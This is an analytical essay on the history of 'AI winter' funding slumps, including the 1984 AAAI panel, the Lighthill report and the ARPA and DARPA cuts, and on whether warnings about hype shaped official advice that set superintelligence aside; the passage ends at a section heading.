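# Warnings of another AI winter and their place in official advice on artificial intelligence

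## What the warning says and how its influence can be tested

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence research, and interest in it, fall sharply after a boom. Researchers commonly count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, though the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the first never took place. From about 2009 to 2022, some AI researchers warned governments and the public that inflated promises or fear of superintelligent machines might bring on another. Some official advice from those years set superintelligence aside and covered only AI systems already in use or close to it. Whether the warning was sound is a separate question from how far it explains that advice, because a committee can accept a bad argument or reject a good one.

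Both questions arise from *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by a select committee of the House of Lords, Britain's upper chamber. In the opening chapter, the members recalled the two AI winters and thought it wise to add "a note of caution" about the excitement at the time. They nevertheless expected interest and investment to last this time, because companies were already selling products that used AI. In the summary, they wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

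The committee said it used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems because these had made the recent progress and would probably affect people's lives most. General AI had seen "little to no progress", a judgement for which the committee cited the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. This reasoning does not depend on past AI winters, so the passages above do not show that the committee focused on mundane AI because exaggeration had twice damaged the field.

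### Terms

Narrow AI performs specific tasks, such as recognising speech, and cannot apply that ability to most other tasks. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is far more capable than people in nearly every mental task. Writers often treat general AI and superintelligence as the same thing, but a person can expect the first and doubt the second. If nobody is close to building general AI, that is a reason to set both aside, but a reason to doubt superintelligence may not apply to general AI.

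Existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and superintelligence is one possible source. In January 2026, according to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the Lords asked ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and feared that only about five years might remain to do so. The loss of most people's jobs to superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, but not necessarily an existential one.

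Hype means claims about a technology's present or future abilities that go beyond the evidence available when the claims are made. Whether a claim later comes true does not affect whether it was hype, so a careful forecast that turns out wrong does not count. The definition of an AI winter leaves the cause of the slump open. If it included only slumps caused by broken promises, the warning would be true by definition and no archival evidence could count against it.

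Official advice covers reports, inquiries, testimony and strategies written for or by a government or legislature.

### The panel of 1984

The phrase "AI winter" goes back at least to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. The field was booming at the time. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had begun a large Strategic Computing Initiative, Japan had its Fifth Generation computer project, and companies were rushing to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

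Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the session, described "deep unease" among researchers who had been around for more than about four years, and outlined a worst case for the next five years. Autonomous vehicles would have failed to roll, the Strategic Computing Initiative would have collapsed, and Japan's government would have left computing. Every start-up would have failed, the large companies would have lost interest, and researchers would be hurriedly renaming their projects because nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people were already calling this condition the "AI Winter", which had prompted someone to ask whether "nuclear winter" was what happened when the funding for nuclear weapons ran out. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, explains that scientists were then debating whether soot from a nuclear war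 would block enough sunlight to cool the planet disastrously. McDermott thought neither the worst case nor a milder version very likely, but wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public. Haigh concludes that by the end of the decade the worst case was coming true much as McDermott had described it.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how a winter could come about. He said large companies were setting up AI groups faster than the field could train people, so many of the staff they hired had only read a book on the subject. He predicted that these groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that the companies' presidents would then complain about AI to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, over the heads of the research agency's staff. Schank did not say what would follow, but John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon, a later speaker, said that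 science loses its funding once big business is angry.

A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* gives a different account of the panel. It names Schank and Marvin Minsky as the speakers and describes a chain in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, then to funders, until serious research ends. Minsky does not speak in the transcript, and no panelist describes that chain. Schank told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". If he was right, preventing a winter depends on whether paying customers get working products, and more sober newspaper articles would do little to help.

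The panel also did not agree that disappointment leads to cuts. John McDermott described four mistaken expectations people might have, about which tasks AI could perform, how little training its builders needed, how often projects succeeded, and how rarely a finished system made mistakes. In each case he expected disappointed people to become better informed and carry on. Ron Ohlander of DARPA had spent about three years at a naval electronics command where practically every computing project ran into trouble, and the government had kept buying such systems because there were also key successes. An audience member then raised DARPA's own speech-recognition programme of the early 1970s. People had perceived it as a failure, and a severe retrenchment had followed. Ohlander, who knew the story second-hand, attributed the cut to politics and newer priorities, and put the chance of a repeat at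 nil. He was speaking for a funder and had some interest in sounding steady, but his answer offers the main alternative to the warning's account of events, which is that funders can drop a disappointing programme for reasons that have little to do with the disappointment.

Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, had just spent several days discussing AI with members of the public. He had found exaggerated hopes, but also "exaggerated fears" of surveillance, of losing one's job to a machine, and of becoming a cog in a machine. He did not think these fears were groundless, and he urged researchers to address them early with a considered position. He did not argue that they would cause the field to lose its funding. Drew McDermott used "big backlash" to mean the anger of funders and customers at products that had failed.

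### Two arguments under one name

Later versions of the warning often combine two arguments. The disappointment argument is the older. Yann LeCun, formerly Facebook's AI director, put it in a sentence that Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* reprinted in 2018: AI had gone through several winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". Spelled out, it runs:

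1. Researchers, companies or reporters make claims about AI that go beyond the evidence.
2. Funders and customers believe them and expect results to match.
3. The results fall short.
4. Because of the shortfall, and not for some unrelated reason, funders cut their support.
5. The cuts reach the whole field, including people who never promised too much.

Step 4 is the one John McDermott doubted and the hardest to establish, because a cut can follow a boom and a letdown without the letdown having caused it. Even for the late 1980s, Haigh lists the Reagan administration's budget cuts alongside the disappointing projects.

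Even if all five steps are true, the field could still gain more from hype than it loses. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, traces much of the field's early money to hype. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. On Garvey's account, such predictions helped persuade the newly formed ARPA, as DARPA was then called, to fund AI at unprecedented levels for a decade before the cuts came. A researcher in 1957 who cared only about total funding might have made the same predictions even knowing that cuts would follow. Showing that hype harms the field overall requires comparing what the field gains from hype with what it later loses, and the five steps cover only the losses.

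The backlash argument starts from fear:

1. People with authority or a large audience say that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The public and legislators come to fear it.
3. The fear turns into hostility toward AI in general, so that people refuse products or governments restrict research.
4. The hostility costs the field funding and trust.
5. The danger is too small or too remote to justify that cost.

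Witnesses to the Lords committee reasoned this way when they feared that AI would face the same hostility as genetically modified crops had. The fifth premise often goes unstated, but the argument needs it, because if the danger is real, lost funding and tighter rules may be the right response.

The disappointment argument holds that people turn away from AI because it can do less than they hoped, while the backlash argument holds that they turn away because they think it can do too much. Evidence for one gives very little support to the other. Even proof that ARPA cut its grants in the 1970s out of anger at broken promises would not show whether a warning about extinction makes voters want less AI research, or whether legislators act on such feelings. Testing the disappointment argument requires records of what researchers promised and why officials cut funding, along with funding figures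 from before and after the cuts. The relevant evidence for the backlash argument is surveys, experiments in which people hear about catastrophic risk, and the histories of other technologies that frightened the public.

Garvey's history already gives some reason to doubt the third and fourth premises of the backlash argument. Anxiety about automation was high in the United States between 1956 and 1963. A government bibliography listed more than 800 publications on the implications of automation, and President Kennedy called unemployment caused by technology the major domestic challenge of the 1960s. ARPA's funding for AI grew in the same period. The fear faded in the late 1960s, when it became clear that the feared machines were not coming, and the funding cuts followed. In the early 1980s Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, toured American universities warning that Japan's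 Fifth Generation project threatened the country's economic position. The Strategic Computing Initiative followed within months of his 1983 book on the subject, and Feigenbaum later said that the book had helped sell the initiative.

Neither episode settles how a warning that AI could kill everyone would affect funding, and the effect might be quite different. Feigenbaum's readers feared that a rival nation might get the technology first, which is a reason to spend more on it, and automation threatened jobs rather than human survival. But alarm about AI does not always reduce its funding, and anyone who predicts that it will has to specify what kind of alarm they mean and who feels it.

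### From "hype is harmful" to leaving superintelligence out

Even if both arguments are correct, it does not follow that official advice should leave out superintelligence. That conclusion requires further assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about them.

The assumption that talk of superintelligence is itself hype is right about some of it, such as a confident arrival date with no evidence behind it. But a committee that writes "we cannot rule this out within fifty years, and these developments would change our minds" may be claiming no more than the evidence allows. The evidence also changes, so the right answer for 2010 may not be the right answer for 2022.

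Garvey's work gives some support to those who class the warnings as hype, because it treats threats as similar to promises: both are claims about what machines will do. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and critic of the field, had made a similar point in 1983, when he wrote that the machines Japan supposedly threatened to build were nearly the ones Simon and Newell had announced in 1958. On this view, warnings of superintelligence also advertise AI. Even so, the disappointment argument fits such warnings badly, because funders have not paid for a catastrophe and will not feel cheated if none occurs. The speaker may lose credibility, and perhaps the field will lose some too, but this effect is weaker than the disappointment of a customer whose product does not work.

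It must also be true that official discussion would feed the hopes and fears in question. A sober chapter on superintelligence might instead calm readers who know the subject only from films, and Waldrop's advice in 1984 rested on roughly that hope. Leaving the subject out must also do less harm than it prevents. To judge that, a committee needs an estimate of how likely superintelligence is and how badly it could go, which the history of research funding can't provide.

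Committees may also leave out superintelligence for other reasons. They may think it too distant, they may believe that it distracts from present problems, as some witnesses told the Lords committee, or their remit may exclude it. Hansard has a recent example of the first reason. In February 2026 Lord Ranger of Northwood told the House that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and on that timing alone he turned at once to the needs of small British AI companies.

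### Reading a document for the warning's influence

A near-term focus alone is therefore poor evidence that the warning shaped a document. The document's stated reasons are better evidence. A stated reason is a consideration that the document itself gives for its conclusion, not one that merely appears in it or that readers infer. When a document concludes that superintelligence deserves little or no attention, the warning may be a stated reason for that conclusion, may appear without being tied to it, or may be absent. The following examples are invented.

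- Stated reason: a science council writes, "Exaggerated claims led to the funding cuts of the 1980s. We therefore confine our advice to systems that exist today and make no recommendation on superintelligence." The word "therefore" joins the warning to the conclusion.
- Present but not tied: a parliamentary committee describes both AI winters in a chapter on history. Forty pages later it sets superintelligence aside because its witnesses consider it many decades away. Delete the history chapter and the conclusion keeps all its support.
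- Absent: a transport ministry publishes a strategy for self-driving vehicles. It never mentions superintelligence, past winters, hype or public backlash.

Real documents can be hard to classify. If a committee quotes a witness who fears a public backlash but does not adopt the point, the warning is present but not tied to the advice being examined. The same is true of a report that cites past winters as a reason to invest carefully, because that advice is about money. When a document does give the warning as a reason, it must also be clear which argument the document relies on. A committee that fears broken promises has not necessarily accepted the claim that frightening people reduces support for the field.

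The test can miss the warning's influence, since an adviser may have pressed it on officials in a meeting that left no trace in the text. It can also overstate that influence, since authors may cite a respectable historical lesson to justify a choice they had already made for other reasons. Drafts, minutes and witness evidence can sometimes reveal either error. Where none survive, a claim that the warning secretly influenced a document is a guess.

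## Archival evidence: the funding cuts of the 1970s and late 1980s

The warning of another AI winter rests on the claim that earlier ones came about because researchers promised too much and disappointed funders then cut their funding. Records from the 1970s and 1980s support this claim for only some of the cuts. Funders also had reasons that had little to do with promises, including a law about military research, a tight federal budget and a quarrel at the University of Edinburgh.

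### What Lighthill concluded

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh, which had one of the two main British AI groups (the other was at Sussex), also wanted a DEC-10, the American computer that most of their US colleagues used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked an outsider, James Lighthill, for an opinion. Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. He claimed no previous acquaintance with AI, as John McCarthy of Stanford pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

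Lighthill spent about two months on the subject and finished in July 1972. The council published the survey early the next year, together with four replies. In *Lighthill Report* (1973), Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues disagree mainly about how to divide the field, because Lighthill's verdict depended on the division. He sorted AI research into three categories:

- Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to take over specific human tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating, assembling products and working out chemical structures.
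- Category B, building robots, covered programs and machines that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. They planned, conversed or played games inside a small artificial world, such as a chessboard or a table with coloured blocks on it.
- Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models of the brain and mind that researchers could check against biological or psychological data.

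Lighthill thought that automation was closer to control engineering, and brain modelling closer to neurobiology, than they were to each other. He argued that only robot-building connected them, so AI was a single field only if robot-building succeeded, and he concluded that it was failing.

He praised some of the work. Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds, worked well because its makers had given it a great deal of knowledge about chemistry. AI researchers had invented programming languages that other programmers found invaluable, and computer models had helped psychologists discard theories that could not work. But he thought that both automation and brain modelling had achieved much less than their practitioners had hoped. Large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and machine translation had produced very little for its cost.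 Meanwhile, conventional engineering had advanced. A British automatic landing system without AI had satisfied a regulator that required a failure rate below one in ten million.

Lighthill judged robot-building most harshly. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of quite different shapes. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club.

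Lighthill's main technical explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten options at each of twelve steps faces a trillion possible sequences. Each further step multiplies the total by ten, so a computer ten times faster can search only one step deeper in the same time. Programs avoided this problem when programmers gave them detailed human knowledge of the task, but that knowledge was of little use for other tasks. Lighthill therefore found the evidence fairly encouraging for highly specialised programs and "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones.

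The best counterexample was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, later known as SHRDLU, which held a typed conversation in English about a simulated table of blocks. Lighthill admired it and devoted a postscript to it, but doubted that its methods would work in a larger world. Winograd came to agree. According to Haigh's history of the 1980s AI boom, published in Communications of the ACM, he later said that the famous conversation had followed a careful script and that the program had never worked reliably even with blocks.

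Failed predictions played a smaller part in Lighthill's argument. He wrote that publicised claims had gone beyond what most researchers expected, and that the "lamentable failure of such inflated predictions" had embarrassed those researchers. In 1972, respected scientists were still telling him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He took this as a reason to check earlier predictions against results.

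These correspondents were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In 1972 Donald Michie, the founder of the Edinburgh group, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts by an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, about 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 per cent expected to wait more than 50. The poor results and the combinatorial explosion were enough to support Lighthill's case against robot-building, even without the wild predictions.

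Lighthill wrote that if robot-builders kept missing their stated aims, they might lose prestige, and their funding would eventually fall. This is an early version of the argument that disappointment leads to funding cuts, and Lighthill thought the cuts would be deserved. He also refused to base any research decision on speculation about the years after 2000, which he considered too uncertain to be worth mentioning. A later committee could have set superintelligence aside for the same reason without knowing anything about AI winters.

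### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He argued that Lighthill had misdescribed category B, and that the B ought to stand for "basic" research. Its purpose was to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not a factory or a brain used them. He said that most of the field's new concepts had come from this work, and that without it the other two categories would run short of ideas and trained people. Sutherland also thought that the failure of the wilder forecasts was irrelevant to the merit of researchers' achievements. He wrote that it would have been remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched human intelligence in 25 years.

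But Sutherland also gave the council reasons to hold back. He said there was little first-class basic AI research in Britain, that much of the work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million at once would not be profitable. He proposed an American computer, more studentships, and five to seven years of generous support for any individual who could make a real contribution.

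Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill and disputed that AI researchers had invented the techniques Sutherland credited to them. Needham called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. He thought it would be disastrous either to refuse it support or to give it privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh but not in Michie's department, also accepted most of Lighthill's criticism. He thought AI's main scientific value was in what it could show about human thought, and suggested "cognitive science" as a name for the disciplines it would enrich.

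Michie had the most to lose. He objected that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their views, although the report listed them among its influences, and had not asked to see the robotics work when he visited Edinburgh. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics and which nobody would describe as the link between aircraft and birds. He also pointed out that a panel of computing professionals had recently advised the council to give special encouragement to the machine side of AI. The council therefore already had favourable advice when it received Lighthill's survey.

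McCarthy and Michie faced Lighthill in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in June 1973. McCarthy (1990) recalled trying to show that slow progress does not discredit a science. His example was turbulence, a problem in Lighthill's own field that researchers had studied for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence, which left McCarthy "completely floored". McCarthy regretted that the BBC had cut the exchange, since it might have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. Other researchers kept working on turbulence and made considerable advances.

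### Why the council wanted the report

Lighthill described his survey as independent, but Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's and Michie's private papers to show that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer" before he began. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) follows Agar, calls the steer "quite a strong" one, and adds that the council seems to have worried about costs. In *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, but he cites no document for that intention. A steer could also mean that Flowers told Lighthill what answer he expected. That would damage the report's claim to independence, but it would not prove that the council had already decided on a cut.

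Agar's other main finding is that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, and once held back a paper for sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers could understand it. Someone with that belief would probably have rated robot-building poorly, because it had no immediate use, even if AI researchers had made no predictions. That objection may not have applied very well to Edinburgh, though. Agar notes that Michie liked projects with possible industrial uses and had helped to launch a company that sold software for the group's programming language.

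The AI group at Edinburgh had also made enemies in departments with heavy teaching duties. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, attributed this to the group's concentration of talent, its publicity and its light teaching load. In 1982 Lighthill wrote to the head of the research council that his report had allowed the university to reorganise its AI work, which then flourished "while Michie moved to the sidelines". He described the report's main effect at Edinburgh as a change in who ran the research. Lighthill was defending his reputation in the letter, however, and Michie spent years complaining that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty.

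### British funding before and after

Lighthill's published survey contains no costed recommendations, and he removed his comments on particular British projects before publication. The council itself decided to cut funding. The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted by Muehlhauser, write that the government then ended support for AI in all but two universities. According to an introduction to a later copy of the report, British academics and funders suffered a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade, but AI research continued.

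None of these accounts gives the council's AI spending in pounds for the years before and after 1973, so the size of the fall is unknown. Ending support at "all but two universities" may not have meant near-abolition, because Britain had only two main groups to begin with. If those two kept their grants, the council may have closed many small projects and saved little money. Sussex and Edinburgh could equally have lost a great deal of their funding while keeping some support.

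Agar records that by October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer were recommending a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities" for Edinburgh. The month before, the council had held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a British name for much of the same research. The meeting's findings became part of the government's Alvey programme for advanced computing.

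Hype contributed to the British cut by making a sceptical reviewer more suspicious. The council's concern about costs, Lighthill's preference for applied work and the hostility towards Michie's group seem to have mattered at least as much. The technical objection was also valid, since general-purpose programs did not work in 1972 and more modest forecasts would not have changed that.

### The American cuts and their own causes

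American AI research had very few funders. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, describes how ARPA's computing office turned a collection of small projects into a large field after 1962. At MIT, about a third of the $2.3 million annual budget for a project on shared computing went to AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA chose well-connected laboratories without formal competition and did not ask them for particular results. Researchers could do nearly as they liked, but a change of policy in one office could hurt every major laboratory at once.

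The clearest case of cuts caused by disappointment came before any supposed winter. In 1966 a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. Officials had paid for a promised result, and when they learned that it was not coming, they cancelled the government's translation projects. The cut did not spread to the rest of AI. ARPA's laboratories were doing well in the late 1960s, which counts against the last step of the disappointment argument, that cuts reach people who never promised too much.

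The cuts of the 1970s also had a political cause. In 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct relationship to a military function. Haigh dates a similar ban on ARPA to 1973 and attributes it to fear, strengthened by the Vietnam War, that the armed forces were gaining too much influence over university research. ARPA then asked for a more direct military justification and attached more conditions to its grants, while the National Science Foundation took on more of the basic research. The Lighthill report came after the 1969 law, so it can't have prompted it, and the motive Haigh gives for the later ban doesn't concern AI's performance.

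The law and the disappointment probably combined to cause the cuts. A laboratory that must justify itself to the military has a stronger case if its earlier work has proved useful, and much of the AI work of the 1960s had not. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, published by Technology's Stories, Garvey gives the disappointment more weight and writes that ARPA "sobered up" when the promised machines failed to appear. Wikipedia's *AI winter* also cites the agency's frustration with its speech-understanding programme at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975. Comparing AI with other basic computing research that ARPA supported, such as graphics, would be one way to separate the two causes. Both should have suffered if the law was mainly responsible, but AI should have lost much more if broken promises were. Neither Garvey nor Haigh makes that comparison.

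At SRI, a research institute in California, ARPA's new expectations exposed the AI group to criticism despite its achievements in planning and machine vision. The group had built Shakey, a mobile robot that worked out its own plans. When funding for the robot ran out, Peter Hart, one of the researchers, moved to work on a computer program that gave geological advice. Lighthill had predicted much the same shift, from general robots to specialised AI, for the field as a whole.

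### Whether the field shrank in the 1970s

Haigh uses two measures to argue against an AI winter in the 1970s. The first is membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The second measure is the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of English-language books, which stopped rising for a time in the mid-1960s, the field's supposed golden age, but rose steadily through the 1970s.

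Neither count measures funding. Joining a society costs little, and a book that attacks AI uses the phrase as often as one that praises it. Haigh accepts that the most visible laboratories may have suffered, and suggests that their researchers and graduates shaped later accounts of the period because they gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. An AI winter, as defined earlier, requires a fall in both funding and interest. Haigh's figures show convincingly that interest did not fall in the United States, but they don't show how much money the elite laboratories lost.

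Nils Nilsson, who worked at SRI and later wrote a history of AI, believed total funding held up. Muehlhauser quotes his view that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research in the 1970s, while the promise of important applications sustained support from government and industry. Nilsson counted 1975 to 1985 as boom years. The inventor Danny Hillis similarly remembered MIT's AI laboratory as being in "explosive growth" in 1974, the year Wikipedia gives for the start of the first AI winter. These are recollections rather than financial records, but they come from two of the institutions where a collapse in ARPA's support should have been easiest to see.

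Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and tracked down many predictions in their original context to see what forecasters should learn from past errors. He did not investigate how funding responded to hype, but listed that among the questions he would have liked to pursue. While his review is good evidence of what researchers promised, it therefore provides very little evidence of why officials cut funding.

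He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers have exaggerated some of it. The best-known example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as able to explore the Moon for months, although it could barely travel along a straight corridor. The reporter had inflated the claims of researchers who were already optimistic, and officials who read the magazine could have blamed the researchers for the reporter's exaggeration as well as their own optimism.

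Some informed people also resisted the optimism at the time. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce, who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". He later chaired the committee whose report ended the translation projects. The disappointment argument depends on funders having believed the promises, but at least one influential adviser had never believed them.

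### The boom in expert systems

After the mid-1970s few researchers talked about achieving human-level AI soon. The next boom was in expert systems, a more modest product. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a human specialist, wrote candidate rules and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the judgement of a skilled professional.

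The standard evidence that expert systems could be profitable was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon designed for the computer manufacturer DEC. XCON turned a customer's order into a complete list of parts and their arrangement. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. According to Russell and Norvig, by 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions.

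Keeping the rules correct was expensive because products and procedures changed, and someone who understood both the rules and the business had to update the program. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $200,000 a person, they would have cost less than $12 million a year, so DEC was probably still gaining if its claimed savings were accurate. Most companies had no comparable savings to pay for such a team. They had bought software to replace scarce experts, but they needed AI specialists to run it, and a shortage of those specialists had pushed up wages.

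Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and reached the market at about the same time. Relational databases too began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, and start-ups close to universities sold them. Companies such as Oracle made them a standard part of business. Early enthusiasm did not ruin relational databases, because ordinary companies could use them. The comparison suggests that expert systems collapsed more because they were hard to use than because of the earlier excitement.

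Makers of Lisp computers had a separate problem. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI, and ordinary machines ran it slowly. Two companies founded by people from MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. By the late 1980s, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough for most buyers, and the market for the special machines collapsed. Customers could switch even if they were still satisfied with AI. A count of failed AI companies includes these manufacturers, though they failed largely because other hardware became better and cheaper.

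### Government programmes in the 1980s

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could address in ordinary language. Other governments responded with their own programmes, including Britain's Alvey programme, worth £350 million, of which £200 million was public money, and the European Community's ESPRIT. Most of Alvey's subjects, including chip design and software engineering, lay outside AI, so one can't tell from its total how much British AI research gained, although the programme is sometimes described as restoring what Britain had cut after Lighthill.

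In the United States, DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and won support from Congress by promising direct military uses. Its planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. Work on speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its plan for a self-driving land vehicle, though later self-driving vehicles built on research it had funded at Carnegie-Mellon.

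The strongest evidence in either decade that disappointment with AI led to funding cuts is that DARPA promised specific machines and then dropped its main demonstration when the technology was not ready. But Haigh also mentions the Reagan administration's budget cuts, and the agency's leaders redirected money for computer research towards high-performance numerical computing, which had its own list of "grand challenges". Even a well-managed AI programme might have lost some of its funding to that work.

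DARPA's funding for AI reportedly fell by about a third between 1987 and 1989. The origin of this figure is uncertain, and neither Haigh nor Muehlhauser gives it or the budgets needed to calculate it. Its meaning would also depend on what the total included. Strategic Computing funded microelectronics and parallel supercomputers as well as AI, and a project that was no longer labelled AI could drop out of the total but keep its grant. Unless someone can match the figure to a budget table, it is weak evidence of how far funding fell and no evidence of why it fell.

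Other signs of decline are clearer. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, a later article in Communications of the ACM, describes investors losing interest in AI start-ups and grants becoming harder to get, with fewer opportunities for graduate students and young researchers. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. By 2010, mentions of AI in English-language books had fallen to less than a third of their peak. Conference attendance had begun to drop before DARPA gave up its vehicle, so the agency's retreat can't have started the decline.

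The slump was real but uneven. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established academics left in large numbers. Some company groups carried on under other names, and rule-based programs returned in the 1990s as "business logic". In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Perhaps the most ambitious American project of the decade was Cyc, an attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. The industrial consortium that paid for Cyc kept it until 1994, when the consortium was falling apart, and the project then continued as a private company. Its survival suggests that funders did not simply cut the projects that promised the most.

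Hype explains much more of the late-1980s decline than of the 1970s cuts. It attracted companies that could not maintain what they bought, and it led DARPA to commit to a vehicle that nobody could yet build. Upkeep costs, cheaper hardware and federal budgets account for much of the rest, but the available figures do not allow a more precise breakdown.

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial systems. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The best-documented AI winter therefore followed inflated claims about narrow, near-term products. That is a poor reason for official advisers to discuss only such products, and a better reason to check what vendors and research agencies say about systems already on sale.

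Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding had been hard to get, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If Winston was right, funding cuts can cause hype as well as follow from it, and researchers will find it hardest to follow advice to promise less when money is short.

### Whether fear of machines played a part

There is little fear of dangerous machines in these records. Lighthill cited *Frankenstein* as evidence that people have always found artificial beings captivating, which he thought might explain why scientists enjoyed building robots. Longuet-Higgins came closer to a warning. He feared that automation, if it developed without regard to the study of human thought, would "inflict multiple injuries on human society". He gave this as a reason to support research on the mind, and did not suggest that machines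 might take control or that the council should spend less.

Garvey shows that alarm over automation in the United States ran high while ARPA's AI funding was growing and had faded before the cuts. In 1964, after a petition about the dangers of "cybernation" (automation by computer), President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject. The public fear that did reduce military spending on AI was about the Pentagon's influence over universities. In the 1980s, fear of Japanese competition brought in money for AI, and Haigh does not mention fear of AI among the causes of the later bust.

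The two winters are therefore not a precedent for the backlash argument, but they do not refute it either, since hardly anyone in 1973 or 1987 believed that a dangerous machine was close. In the early 1960s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered what people would do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over, but judged from the machines of the day that this was a long way off, if it ever came. A public that shared this view had little reason to demand an end to AI research, so its calm is weak evidence of how people would react to a machine they believed could harm them.

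## What AI researchers said in public, and how others answered

The two earlier funding cuts gave AI researchers some reason to fear that broken promises would lead to another, but almost no reason to fear that public alarm would. Yet much of what prominent researchers said in public between 2008 and 2020 was about alarm. Most thought superintelligence was too distant to worry about, and several said the worry distracted from real problems. Few mentioned research funding or AI winters, and those who did were usually complaining about something other than talk of superintelligence.

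### Before the deep-learning boom

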